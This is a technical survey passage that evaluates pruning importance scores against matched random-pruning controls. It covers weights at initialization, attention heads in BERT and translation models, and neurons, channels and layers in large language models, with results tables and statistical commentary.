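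Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, looked for an explanation in the distribution of weights after pruning. They measured the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into another. For SNIP on ResNet-20, the distance from the original pruned network was 0.015 after shuffling and 0.048 for plain random pruning. They suggest that shuffled networks perform like the original pruned network because their weights have a similar distribution, though they don't claim this is the full explanation.

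The distance measurement probably explains less than it seems to. Shuffling and plain random pruning both keep a random sample of each layer's initial weights, so the surviving weights should have the same distribution either way. The gap between the two distances presumably comes from the removed weights, which are counted as zeros. If so, the measurement mostly reflects the fact that shuffling preserves the layer shares.

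### Shuffling after training

In a trained network, the order of the weights by magnitude is informative. When Frankle and colleagues pruned a trained ResNet-20 by magnitude and retrained it, it kept its full accuracy with up to 73.8% of the weights removed. When they shuffled which weights to remove within each layer, it kept full accuracy only up to 49%. Networks pruned before training and networks pruned after it both went through a full training schedule after pruning, so the chance to compensate during that schedule can't by itself explain why shuffling was harmless before training.

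The magnitude ranking becomes informative fairly early in training. Shuffling began to reduce accuracy after about 13 of 160 epochs on ResNet-20, 26 of 160 on VGG-16 and 10 of 200 on ResNet-18. This fits the explanation that methods that pruned after a single epoch in Lubana and Dick's experiment got different results because of their layer shares. However, that experiment removed whole filters, which may behave differently from single weights.

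Other scores gained less from training. On trained networks, shuffling SNIP's choices substantially harmed only ResNet-18 and made almost no difference to VGG-16. Shuffling had a limited effect on GraSP and even improved SynFlow on ResNet-20. Scoring a trained network therefore doesn't guarantee an informative ranking.

### Random tickets

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, independently ran the shuffle test on ResNet32 and VGG19 and also found no loss of accuracy for SNIP or GraSP. They also tested lottery tickets, a method that trains the full network, keeps the weights that end up largest, resets them to their initial values and trains again. Shuffling did not reduce accuracy there either, even though the ranking came from a trained network. The same kind of ranking does matter when the surviving weights keep their trained values. Whether a ranking is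 informative can therefore depend on the pruned network's starting weights as well as on the score.

In another test, they computed the rankings on images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real data. These networks were as accurate as those pruned with real data, so the scores were evidently not identifying weights that suited the task.

Su and colleagues went on to choose the layer shares by a simple rule and the weights within each layer at random. They call the resulting networks random tickets. In layer $l$ of an $L$-layer ResNet, the share of weights kept is proportional to

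$$(L-l+1)^2 + (L-l+1)$$

so it falls to about a quarter of its starting value halfway through the network. The final layer is an exception and keeps 30%. For VGG networks, the rule divides this expression by $l^2$, so the share falls faster. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Su and colleagues didn't test lottery tickets on TinyImageNet.

| Network and data | Intact | Removed | Lottery ticket | SNIP | GraSP | Random ticket |
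|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 90% | 92.6 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| | | 98% | 88.9 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 74.6 | 90% | 69.6 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 69.7 |
| | | 98% | 60.2 | 48.0 | 59.3 | 60.1 |
| ResNet32, TinyImageNet | 62.9 | 90% | – | 54.5 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| | | 98% | – | 32.1 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 98% | 10.0 | 81.4 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
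| VGG19, TinyImageNet | 61.6 | 98% | – | 9.4 | 57.1 | 55.9 |

Random tickets match or beat the scores in most rows. SNIP's worst results come from layers that lost nearly all their weights, a failure known as layer collapse. Random tickets use their own layer shares, so the table is not a matched comparison. It shows that choosing weights at random within each layer is enough to compete with these scores when the layer shares are good, while the shuffle test shows that the scores' choices within layers add nothing.

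The scores did contain useful information about layers, however. Su and colleagues chose their rule by looking at what share of the weights SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets kept in each layer, and then trying a few decreasing functions.

They report that one method, magnitude pruning after training followed by retraining from the trained weights, passes their checks. With 95% of ResNet32's weights removed, it reached 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 91.3% when they shuffled the values of the surviving weights within each layer. They consider this a weaker disturbance than shuffling which weights are removed, and infer that the stronger one would also hurt accuracy. That doesn't strictly follow, because shuffling values puts trained weights in the wrong places, while shuffling which weights are removed leaves every surviving weight where it was. Frankle and colleagues' result for trained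 networks is more direct evidence.

Layer shares still matter when the choice within layers is informative. On CIFAR-100 with 98% of ResNet32's weights removed, ordinary magnitude pruning with this kind of retraining reached 59.2% accuracy. Using the random tickets' layer shares, and magnitude only to choose weights within each layer, raised this to 63.4%.

### When random pruning matches the intact network

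Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, find that random pruning before training can preserve a network's full accuracy if the network is large enough and the share pruned in each layer is suitably chosen.

Random pruning worked much better on larger networks. On CIFAR-10, it could hardly match the intact ResNet-20 or ResNet-32 even with only 10% or 20% of the weights removed, but it matched the intact ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 with 60% to 70% removed. Widening ResNet-20 had a similar effect. On ImageNet, random pruning fell short on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 but matched the intact ResNet-101 and Wide ResNet-50 with 30% to 50% removed.

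The layer shares mattered more in small networks. Liu and colleagues compared equal shares with shares copied from SNIP and GraSP, and with a rule called ERK that removes more from large layers. How much ERK keeps of a layer depends on the fraction

$$\frac{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}} + w + h}{n_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{out}}\, w\, h}$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output channels and $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the filters. For 3×3 filters, this fraction is about eight times as large with 64 input and output channels as with 512. On CIFAR-10, equal shares did worse than the other options in small networks but caught up in large ones. ERK did better than SNIP's shares there, while SNIP's shares did better on Wide ResNet-50 with ImageNet.

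In these comparisons, "SNIP" means random pruning with SNIP's layer shares, which is already a matched random control. When ERK beats "SNIP", it therefore shows that ERK's layer shares worked better than SNIP's.

In the headline result, a randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 beat the intact version on ImageNet. The pruned network trained for 100 epochs and the intact one for 90, which may account for part of the difference. The intact network did better than randomly pruned versions with 60% to 85% of their weights removed.

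A test of a ranking should therefore use a sparsity at which the matched control is clearly less accurate than the intact network. That sparsity is higher for larger networks, so one that works for ResNet-20 may be too low for ResNet-110.

### Newer scores

In 2025, Gollini Navarrete and colleagues tested scores based on second derivatives, including several that use Fisher information. The Fisher information of a weight is the average of its squared gradient over $N$ examples:

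$$\hat F_{ii} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

One of their scores, $w_i^2 \hat F_{ii}$, is the average of the squared product of weight and gradient, so it is close to the score Molchanov and colleagues used on trained networks. On a single example, it would rank weights exactly as SNIP does.

Other scores replace $\hat F_{ii}$ with Hutchinson's estimate of the curvature $H_{ii}$, which comes from multiplying the matrix $H$ by vectors of random signs. These scores gave the largest gains. At high sparsity on ResNet-18, $w_i^2 \hat H_{ii}$ beat the best method without a Hutchinson estimate by about 2 points on CIFAR-100 and about 3 on TinyImageNet. The Fisher scores generally did worse than $w_i^2 \hat H_{ii}$, although one that also included the first-order term was among the best on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10. On trained networks, the Fisher scores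 improved greatly and sometimes matched the Hutchinson scores.

The main text includes plain random pruning as a baseline but no shuffle test, so these gains could come from the layer shares, the choice of weights or both. Layer shares can produce gains of this size. In Su and colleagues' results on TinyImageNet, random tickets, which don't rank weights within layers, beat SNIP by almost 12 points at 98% sparsity.

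Another of their findings also suggests that layer shares matter. Updating the batch normalisation statistics before scoring raised the accuracy of one Hutchinson score by 1.6 to 2.4 points at sparsities between 95% and 99%. It also completely prevented layer collapse in VGG19 with 95% of the weights removed. Gollini Navarrete and colleagues also attribute better gradient estimates to the update, which could improve the choice within layers as well.

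*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) does include the shuffle test, for a method that assigns each weight a probability of being kept. On ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10, the method's networks consistently beat their shuffled versions, especially at high sparsity. The share of weights it kept in each layer was also similar to that of other scores, so its advantage more likely comes from which individual weights it keeps. It therefore seems possible to identify early in training which weights to keep within a layer, even though SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning failed to do so before training.

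## Attention heads: when different rankings give similar curves

Random pruning is also a useful check on rankings of attention heads, which researchers often interpret as well as prune. The best-known studies, from 2019 and 2020, used early translation models and BERT, a language model from 2018. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but newer methods still build on the gradient score from these studies.

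### Ablations and pruning curves without a random control

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) studied an English-to-French translation model and BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in accuracy for BERT and in BLEU for the translation model. BLEU scores how closely a translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100.

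In the encoder, the part of the translation model that reads the English sentence, only 8 of 96 heads had an effect distinguishable from zero (p < 0.01), and in four of those eight cases, removing the head improved the translations. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 96 tests, so some of the effects are probably real. The largest effect was a loss of 0.53 BLEU from the full model's score of 36.05. Removing a head raised BLEU in 71 of the 96 cases, and the average change was +0.03. A ranking of the other 88 heads by these measurements would probably reflect noise more than importance.

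The effects were partly repeatable. Michel and colleagues repeated the ablations on a different kind of text, and the effects on the two data sets correlated above 0.5 in both models. However, a few heads with large effects can produce such a correlation even if the order of the rest is arbitrary.

For pruning, they gave each head a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 normally and 0 when the head is off, and scored the head by

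$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

This is the first-order Taylor score applied to a whole head. They then divided the scores in each layer by the layer's ℓ2 norm, which puts all layers on the same scale without changing the order or the coefficient of variation within a layer. In a layer of 12 heads with equal scores, every head then scores 0.29, while a layer with uneven scores has some heads well below that. Global pruning therefore removes heads from the uneven layers first, whether or not those heads matter less.

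Using this gradient score, Michel and colleagues could prune 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable drop in performance. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Ranking the heads by the single-head ablations gave worse results, probably because changes in accuracy or BLEU are noisier than a score based on the loss. They did not plot a curve for random pruning.

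They also plotted pruning curves during the training of a smaller translation model. After one or two epochs, performance fell in a straight line as they removed more heads, and they concluded that most heads were about equally important at that stage. In the additive model, a straight line means only that the ranking is no better than random pruning, and the heads may still differ in importance. From the tenth epoch, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the BLEU score. Random pruning can also produce a curve that starts flat and then drops, so that shape isn't good evidence for the ranking either.

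### Random heads with retraining

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) obtained such a curve from random pruning in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*. They removed random heads from a translation model and from BERT, which have 144 heads each, then retrained the translation model for 30 epochs and BERT for 10. They averaged each result over three random draws.

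Removing 60% of the translation model's heads lowered BLEU by at most 0.15, and removing 75% lowered it by less than 1. Leaving one head in each layer of each attention type (87% removed) lowered BLEU by 1.62 for English to Russian and 1.03 for English to German. In BERT, removing half the heads lowered average accuracy on four tasks by 0.9 points, and removing 90% lowered it by 7.0.

The heads may still have differed in importance before retraining. Michel and colleagues, who did not retrain, found large differences between types of attention. Removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads, which link the translation to the source sentence, was catastrophic, while removing 80% of the heads of either of the other two types still left a BLEU score of around 30.

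Budhraja and colleagues removed heads mostly from one type at a time and report that no type was consistently better to remove after retraining. However, removing mostly decoder self-attention heads, which connect positions within the translation, gave the best result in three of their four settings. With 82% of all heads removed, it beat the alternatives by 0.6 and 0.9 BLEU, which is at least about four standard errors, judging by the typical spread over their draws.

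The choice of layers in BERT also mattered after retraining. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing all the heads from the middle layers did worse than removing them from the same number of layers split between the top and bottom. With six layers stripped of their heads, average accuracy was 86.4% for the middle and 88.3% for the split. Much of this gap probably comes from stripping neighbouring layers, because stripping the top six or the bottom six, which are also neighbours, gave 87.2% and 87.0%. Removing a random half of the heads throughout the model gave 89.0%, more than any of the six-layer choices.

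### Reversing the ranking

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested Michel and colleagues' score. They removed heads and MLPs (the feed-forward blocks that follow attention in each layer) from BERT as long as it kept at least 90% of its performance. The surviving "good" subnetworks typically contained 50% to 70% of the model.

For comparison, they built random subnetworks of the same size, and "bad" ones from the removed components, topped up with randomly chosen components that had survived pruning. They did the same with individual weights ranked by magnitude. They tested every subnetwork straight after pruning, then reset its weights to their pre-trained values, retrained it and tested it again. The table gives average scores out of 100 on seven of their nine language tasks, with five seeds per task. The intact model averages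 80.1.

| Ranking | Stage | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs by gradient score | Straight after pruning | 72.6 | 56.7 | 49.0 |
| | After retraining | 73.7 | 71.0 | 67.4 |
| Single weights by magnitude | Straight after pruning | 74.3 | 33.6 | 32.1 |
| | After retraining | 79.1 | 58.0 | 47.4 |

Both rankings clearly beat random pruning before retraining. After retraining, the magnitude ranking still beats it by 21 points, but the gradient score's lead falls from 15.9 points to 2.7. These leads are somewhat inflated because Prasanna and colleagues used the same data to choose the good subnetworks and to test them.

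The bad subnetworks test the ranking in reverse, by removing the highest-ranked components first. In the additive model, removing the lowest-ranked components first loses $nsr\,\varphi(z)$ less than random pruning, and removing the highest-ranked first loses the same amount more. The gap between the two orders is therefore $2nsr\,\varphi(z)$, twice the gap between the ranking and random pruning. In the uneven case of the 144-head example, pruning a quarter of the heads loses 0.50 points if the lowest-ranked go first, 6.70 if the highest-ranked go first, and 3.60 if the heads are chosen at random. If the measurement error stays the same, detecting a gap twice as large takes only a quarter as many test questions.

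The retrained head and MLP subnetworks show the advantage. The good subnetworks beat the random ones by about one standard error and the bad ones by 6.3 points, or about 2.4 standard errors (treating the seven tasks as independent).

Before retraining, however, the bad subnetworks were only 7.7 points worse than the random ones, about half of the good subnetworks' lead. The topping-up could explain this, because Prasanna and colleagues built each bad subnetwork by removing a random selection of the good components instead of the highest-ranked ones. If the ranking removes a share $p$ of the components, then under the additive model the bad subnetworks' deficit should be $p/(1-p)$ times the good subnetworks' lead. This ratio is between 0.43 and 1 when $p$ is between 30% and 50%, and the observed ratio is 0.48.

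A handful of components can produce a large gap between the two pruning orders. In the earlier example with nine critical heads, removing the highest-ranked quarter lowers performance by 12.2 points and removing the lowest-ranked quarter lowers it by 0.7, even though the order of the other 135 heads is arbitrary. Reversing a global ranking also changes the share of heads removed from each layer, so it is better to reverse the order within each layer and keep those shares fixed, as in a matched random control. Random pruning is still needed as a reference, because interactions between heads can make removing either end of a ranking more harmful than removing a random set.

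Budhraja and colleagues ran a more symmetrical reversal, based on where heads are located. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had found that some heads in translation models stood out, including one in the first layer that mostly attends to rare words. Based on that work, they treated the lower layers of self-attention and the higher layers of encoder-decoder attention as important. They removed heads either mostly from these layers or mostly from the others, then retrained.

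| Heads removed | BLEU, important layers mostly kept | BLEU, important layers mostly pruned |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Keeping the important layers was on average 0.04 BLEU worse than pruning by the reversed ranking, with a standard error of about 0.07. The gap between a ranking and its reverse is twice the gap between the ranking and random pruning, so this ranking is unlikely to beat random pruning by more than 0.05 BLEU after retraining.

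The ranking could still be informative about the model before retraining. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) distinguishes between how important a head is when the other heads stay fixed and how important it is when they can adapt. It also warns that retraining can change heads so much that they no longer correspond to the original ones.

### Unstable rankings with a stable top

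The ranking of heads in BERT varied considerably between training runs. Prasanna and colleagues compared which heads survived pruning under five random seeds, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the task. They attribute this to most heads having low scores, so that one could prune any of them "with about equal success". Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences in head importance, because each seed produced a separately trained model.

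The components that survived under all five seeds were much more useful than others on some tasks. After retraining, subnetworks made only of these components scored 0.80 on judging how similar two sentences are, while random subnetworks of the same size, drawn from the middle of the ranking, scored 0.12. On judging grammaticality, the scores were 0.49 and 0.15. But on classifying film reviews, the random subnetworks did slightly better, at 0.85 compared with 0.84.

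*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) found that the scores of BERT's heads correlate strongly between data sets for similar tasks. This is compatible with the low kappa values if the same few heads score high on each data set and the many low-scoring heads are nearly tied.

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Organized Attention* (2025) reports that some heads were in the bottom tenth by an entropy score in all six batches of data, and suggests that removing such heads could save computation. This repetition is evidence that the score is consistent across batches, but not that it measures how important a head is.

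### Where scores separate from random pruning

A recent study of BERT-base includes the random results that Michel and colleagues lacked. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, combined the gradient score with attention entropy,

$$AE_h = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of its attention that head $h$ gives to position $i$. The entropy is low when a head concentrates on a few positions. After rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1, they scored each head by

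$$\alpha\,I_h + (1-\alpha)(1-AE_h)$$

so the score favours concentrated heads. The table gives average performance on eight language tasks, apparently without retraining. The intact model averages 86.8.

| Heads removed | Random | Gradient score | Gradient and entropy | Concentrated heads first | Weight norm | LLM-Pruner (blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 72.4 | 83.8 |
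| 30% | 79.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 73.6 | 66.9 | 81.1 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 77.6 |

With 10% of heads pruned, the gradient score is less than a point ahead of random pruning, but its lead grows to 4.9 points at 30% and 9.7 at 50%. It leads on seven of the eight tasks at all three levels. The table doesn't include the spread over random draws, which could be considerable. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, performance varied by more than 10 points between random subnetworks on several tasks.

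The curve for random pruning gets steeper as more heads are removed, as it did in Budhraja and colleagues' experiments. Removing the first 10% of heads lowers the score by 1.1 points, while going from 30% to 50% lowers it by an average of 4.9 points per 10% removed.

Pruning heads by weight norm does far worse than random pruning at every share of heads removed. This may be because it removes too many heads from the same layers, but checking that would require a random control that removes the same number of heads from each layer.

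Removing the most concentrated heads first also does worse than random pruning at 30% and 50%. Choi and colleagues present this as a competing method, but as they describe it, the method reverses the entropy term in their own score. If concentrated heads are worth keeping, removing them first should do poorly, so this result supports the entropy term.

Adding entropy to the gradient score improves the average by 0.1, 0.7 and 1.9 points. Choi and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each task and pruning share, which gives the combined score an advantage over the gradient score alone. Their main results on LLaMA-2-7B (a language model), an image transformer and a model for images and text compare only these two scores, so they don't show at what pruning share either score's results start to differ from those of random pruning.

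Part of the gain over random pruning may come from choosing the right layers rather than the right heads within them. On BERT, the gradient score removed heads mainly from the lower layers. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues for removing heads from the highest layers of large language models instead. In those layers, the representations of different words become so similar that attention is nearly uniform, which would make the heads less important. Budhraja and colleagues found no preference between top and bottom layers in BERT. The different models and the retraining may explain the disagreement.

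Good sets of heads to remove can be hard to find by chance. *Pruning Attention Heads of Transformer Models Using A* Search* (2021) used a search algorithm to remove 96 heads from BERT while keeping the loss in accuracy within a fixed limit. In 100 random trials with the same limit, the most common result was about 30 heads removed, and the estimated probability of removing more than 80 was almost zero. The heads were therefore far from interchangeable on that task, but the search's success doesn't show that any particular importance score would have found the same set.

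### A gradient score with low validity

In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, Ye (2026) compared a gradient score with ablation in small transformers that had learned to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had 16 attention heads and 4 MLPs. Ye trained ten models per task on lists of 3 to 7 numbers and tested them on longer lists, where they made more mistakes.

The score was the average size of the gradient with respect to some of a component's weights. Ye compared it with the drop in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its mean. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.73 for reversal and 0.32 for sorting. Ye's plots rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, so they don't show how much the raw scores varied. Still, the score clearly had low validity for sorting.

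The correlations for individual sorting models ranged from −0.11 to 0.73, which Ye describes as unpredictable. Their standard deviation was 0.24. With only 20 components, correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of 0.23, so much of the variation could be due to chance. The one negative value is therefore not good evidence that the ranking was inverted.

Ye's score also differs from Michel and colleagues' Taylor score, which multiplies the gradient by the head's output. Ye's score uses the gradient alone, which measures only sensitivity to a small change in the weights. Low validity for Ye's score therefore doesn't imply low validity for the Taylor score.

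Ye then removed the two components whose importance the gradient understated most. In one sorting model, accuracy on the longer lists fell from 65.0% to 33.0%. Removing the two components whose importance the gradient overstated most raised accuracy to 68.5%. In one reversal model, the same two types of removal reduced accuracy from 35.5% to 0.5% and 8.5%, respectively.

This is partly circular, because Ye used the ablation results to choose the components. A component with a low gradient rank and a high ablation rank will naturally do damage when removed. A direct test of the gradient ranking would compare removing the two lowest-ranked components with removing random pairs.

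The conclusion that high-gradient components are sometimes harmless and sometimes critical also rests on little evidence. Removing them from nine sorting models changed accuracy on lists of familiar lengths by 9 points or less in eight models and lowered it by 39 points in the other.

Selected components can pass a comparison with matched random ones. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026), selected neurons had a larger effect than matched random neurons in all seven dense models.

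## Large language models: layers, channels and experts

Attention heads hold only a small part of the weights in current language models, so compression mostly targets other components. Feed-forward blocks hold 75% of the weights in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, and experts hold 95% in Qwen3.5-122B, a much larger model. Whether a ranking beats random pruning depends on the type of component and the share removed.

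### Channels and neurons

A feed-forward block adds up the contributions of thousands of neurons, also called channels:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on the current word, and $d_i$ is a fixed vector learned in training. Removing the neuron deletes its term from the sum.

Santacroce, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters In The Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?*, pruned the feed-forward layers of GPT-type models and found random pruning comparable to the best established methods on several text-generation tasks. They attribute this to established scores ignoring how distinct the neurons are, which leaves several neurons with similar functions in the pruned model. Xu, Jiayao and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning*, also found random pruning surprisingly effective,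 particularly when the share removed is small. Their own method clusters neurons at random and prunes by activation size. It performs about as well as gradient-based methods and runs up to 50 times faster, but because it still uses a score, its success doesn't show that the choice of neurons is arbitrary.

In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) pruned several different shares of the neurons in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, without retraining, and tested the model on differential equations. Every method removed the same share of each layer, so random pruning is a matched control. The table covers 50 second-order equations. BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 1, compares the written answer with a reference. The intact model has a BLEU of 0.461 and solves 88% of the equations.

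| Neurons removed | BLEU, Taylor | BLEU, Wanda | BLEU, random | Correct, Taylor | Correct, Wanda | Correct, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.436 | 82% | 58% | 48% |
| 10% | 0.434 | 0.395 | 0.314 | 68% | 58% | 22% |
| 20% | 0.399 | 0.391 | 0.016 | 48% | 44% | 0% |

With 5% removed, the Taylor score leads random pruning by 34 points in correct solutions, almost four standard errors, while Wanda's lead of 10 points is only about one. On BLEU, which measures how the formula is written, random pruning is close to the Taylor score and ahead of Wanda. So even at a low share, random pruning can seriously reduce correct solutions while looking harmless on BLEU. With 20% removed, it does badly on both measures.

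A few critical neurons would explain why models deteriorate so quickly under random pruning. Suppose a model can't work without ten particular neurons. The probability that a random mask keeps all ten is 60% when it removes 5% of the neurons, 35% at 10%, 11% at 20%, and 0.1% at 50%. As in the example with nine critical heads, a score only has to rank those ten high to avoid the collapse.

Removing a large share of components creates a different problem, because every method may break the model. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) removed half the feed-forward channels of Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity rose from 6.2 to 607 with LLM-Pruner, 989 with Wanda, 9,790 with magnitude and 17,428 with random pruning. All three scores led to much lower perplexity than random pruning, but all four pruned models averaged between 31% and 34% accuracy on eight question sets, where guessing would give about 34% and the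 intact model reaches 72%. The model pruned by magnitude had the highest accuracy of the four despite the second-highest perplexity.

Retraining can make random pruning competitive again. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) pruned Llama-3.2-1B for Python code, using scores that correlated moderately with measured ablation effects. After moderate retraining, removing random components gave the same performance as removing the lowest-scoring ones. Retraining may also explain why random pruning beat two importance scores in Cheng and colleagues' LLaMA-7B results, even with half the weights removed.

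### Rankings that depend on the calibration text

Scores based on activations or gradients require sample text, called calibration data. Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, measured how far each neuron's rank within its layer moved when they changed this text from $A$ to $B$:

$$d_i = \frac{|r_A(i) - r_B(i)|}{N-1}$$

where $r_A(i)$ and $r_B(i)$ are the two ranks and $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer. With a fresh sample of the same kind of text, the median rank correlation was 0.98. Switching between Wikipedia articles (WikiText2) and newspaper text (PTB) lowered it to 0.62. Some neurons kept nearly the same rank, while others moved a long way.

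This ranking would therefore have done very well in a reliability test on resampled text, although much of the order applied only to that kind of text. In the additive model, the gain over random pruning is proportional to the correlation $r$ between score and damage. So even if each ranking were perfect for its own kind of text, pruning by the Wikipedia ranking would achieve only about 62% of the possible gain on news.

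GPrune-LLM, Liu and colleagues' method, groups neurons that respond similarly to a change of text, ranks them within each group, and then learns how much to prune from each group. The table shows its effect on two existing scores, measured by the average accuracy of the pruned LLaMA2-7B on seven question sets. The model is not retrained after pruning. The intact model scores 62.9%.

| Share removed | Wanda for whole neurons | With GPrune-LLM | FLAP | With GPrune-LLM |
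|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57.3 | 59.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| 30% | 54.6 | 54.5 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| 50% | 39.4 | 45.0 | 41.5 | 46.4 |

The gains are largest with half the model removed, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to calibration bias doing more harm when more of the model is removed. But most of the gain seems to come from learning how much to remove from each group. For FLAP at 50%, this raised accuracy by 3.4 points even when the groups were all the same size and ignored how neurons responded to the text. Better grouping added 0.3 points, and rescoring the unreliable groups added 1.2. The comparisons don't include random pruning, so they don't show how much better either ranking was than chance.

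Using more varied calibration text did not fix the problem by itself. FANG, another scoring method, reached 45.7% at the same share with Wikipedia text alone. Three simple ways of adding newspaper text to the scoring each lowered this, to between 42.0% and 42.8%.

Small changes in a ranking can still have large effects. In the differential-equation experiment, Koltcov and colleagues also let an AI agent design masks. The agent computed Wanda scores over the whole text of the model's answers and removed 20% of the neurons in each layer. About 89% of these neurons were also in the researchers' own Wanda mask of the same size, yet the model solved 70% of the equations with the agent's mask and 44% with the researchers' mask.

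### Layers

A layer in a transformer adds a correction to its input, so one can remove the layer by passing the input straight to the next one. Block influence (BI), the score behind a pruning method called ShortGPT, measures how much a layer changes the direction of the vectors that represent the words:

$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X,t}\!\left[\frac{X_{i,t}^{\top} X_{i+1,t}}{\lVert X_{i,t}\rVert\,\lVert X_{i+1,t}\rVert}\right]$$

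Here $X_{i,t}$ is the vector entering layer $i$ at position $t$, and $X_{i+1,t}$ is the vector leaving it. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so a layer that doesn't change the direction scores zero.

If a layer's correction is at right angles to its input and $a$ times as long, its block influence is $1 - 1/\sqrt{1+a^2}$, or roughly $a^2/2$ for small $a$. Corrections of 10% and 20% give scores of 0.005 and 0.019, so doubling the correction roughly quadruples the score. Block influence therefore spreads layers out more, in relative terms, than the sizes of their corrections do, but the wider spread adds no information about the damage from removing them.

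Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, compared block influence with several other ways of choosing which layers to remove. They removed 25% of the layers from four models and retrained the models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. One of their scores was the perplexity after removing each layer alone, which is a measured ablation effect. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight question sets, where guessing would give about 31%.

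| Model | Intact | Last layers | Random | Perplexity | Block influence | Taylor | Magnitude (ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54.8 | 49.1 | 29.3 | 45.5 | 39.3 | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 59.7 | 50.4 | 29.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 48.7 | 38.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 58.9 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 | 52.7 | 31.1 | 47.7 | 40.8 | 48.0 | 30.2 |

Block influence and perplexity beat random removal on all four models, though perplexity does so only narrowly on Gemma. The Taylor score beats it on three, but on Vicuna both the Taylor score and magnitude tie with random removal. That tie is uninformative because all three pruned versions of Vicuna perform at chance. The scores may have led to different bad choices of layers with the same result.

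The random column is also uncertain. The errors that Lu and colleagues report reflect the number of test questions, not the variation between random choices of layers, which could be large if a few layers are critical. In Koltcov and colleagues' study, the agent concluded in all three of its runs that the first two of the model's 28 layers must be kept. If the same is true of a 32-layer model, a random quarter of its layers has a 44% chance of including at least one of them. The relatively good random result on Gemma may have been luck.

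### Matching a positional rule

Removing the last layers first is the best choice on three of the models and the second best on Gemma. Lu and colleagues conclude that complicated scores aren't needed. The positional rule is still a ranking, with a layer's depth as the score. It requires no data and beats random removal by about 20 points on three models, so the layers are far from interchangeable.

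A score that ties with the positional rule may be highly informative but add no information beyond depth. A tie with random removal, in a test that can detect useful differences, gives no evidence that the score is informative. A score can also do worse than the positional rule but much better than chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, choosing layers by perplexity does 5 points worse than removing the last layers but 17 points better than removing random ones. Comparing a score's choices with random choices from the same part of the model could show what the score adds to depth.

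The rule's advantage also depends on two of the eight question sets, MMLU's exam questions and their Chinese counterpart, CMMLU. Llama-3.1-8B scores 63.4% on MMLU when the rule removes its last layers, but 28.6% when the Taylor score chooses the layers. On the other six sets, it scores 50.6% with the rule and 55.0% with the Taylor score. On Vicuna and Qwen, the rule and the best importance score are within half a point of each other on those six sets. On Gemma, even random removal is within half a point of the rule.

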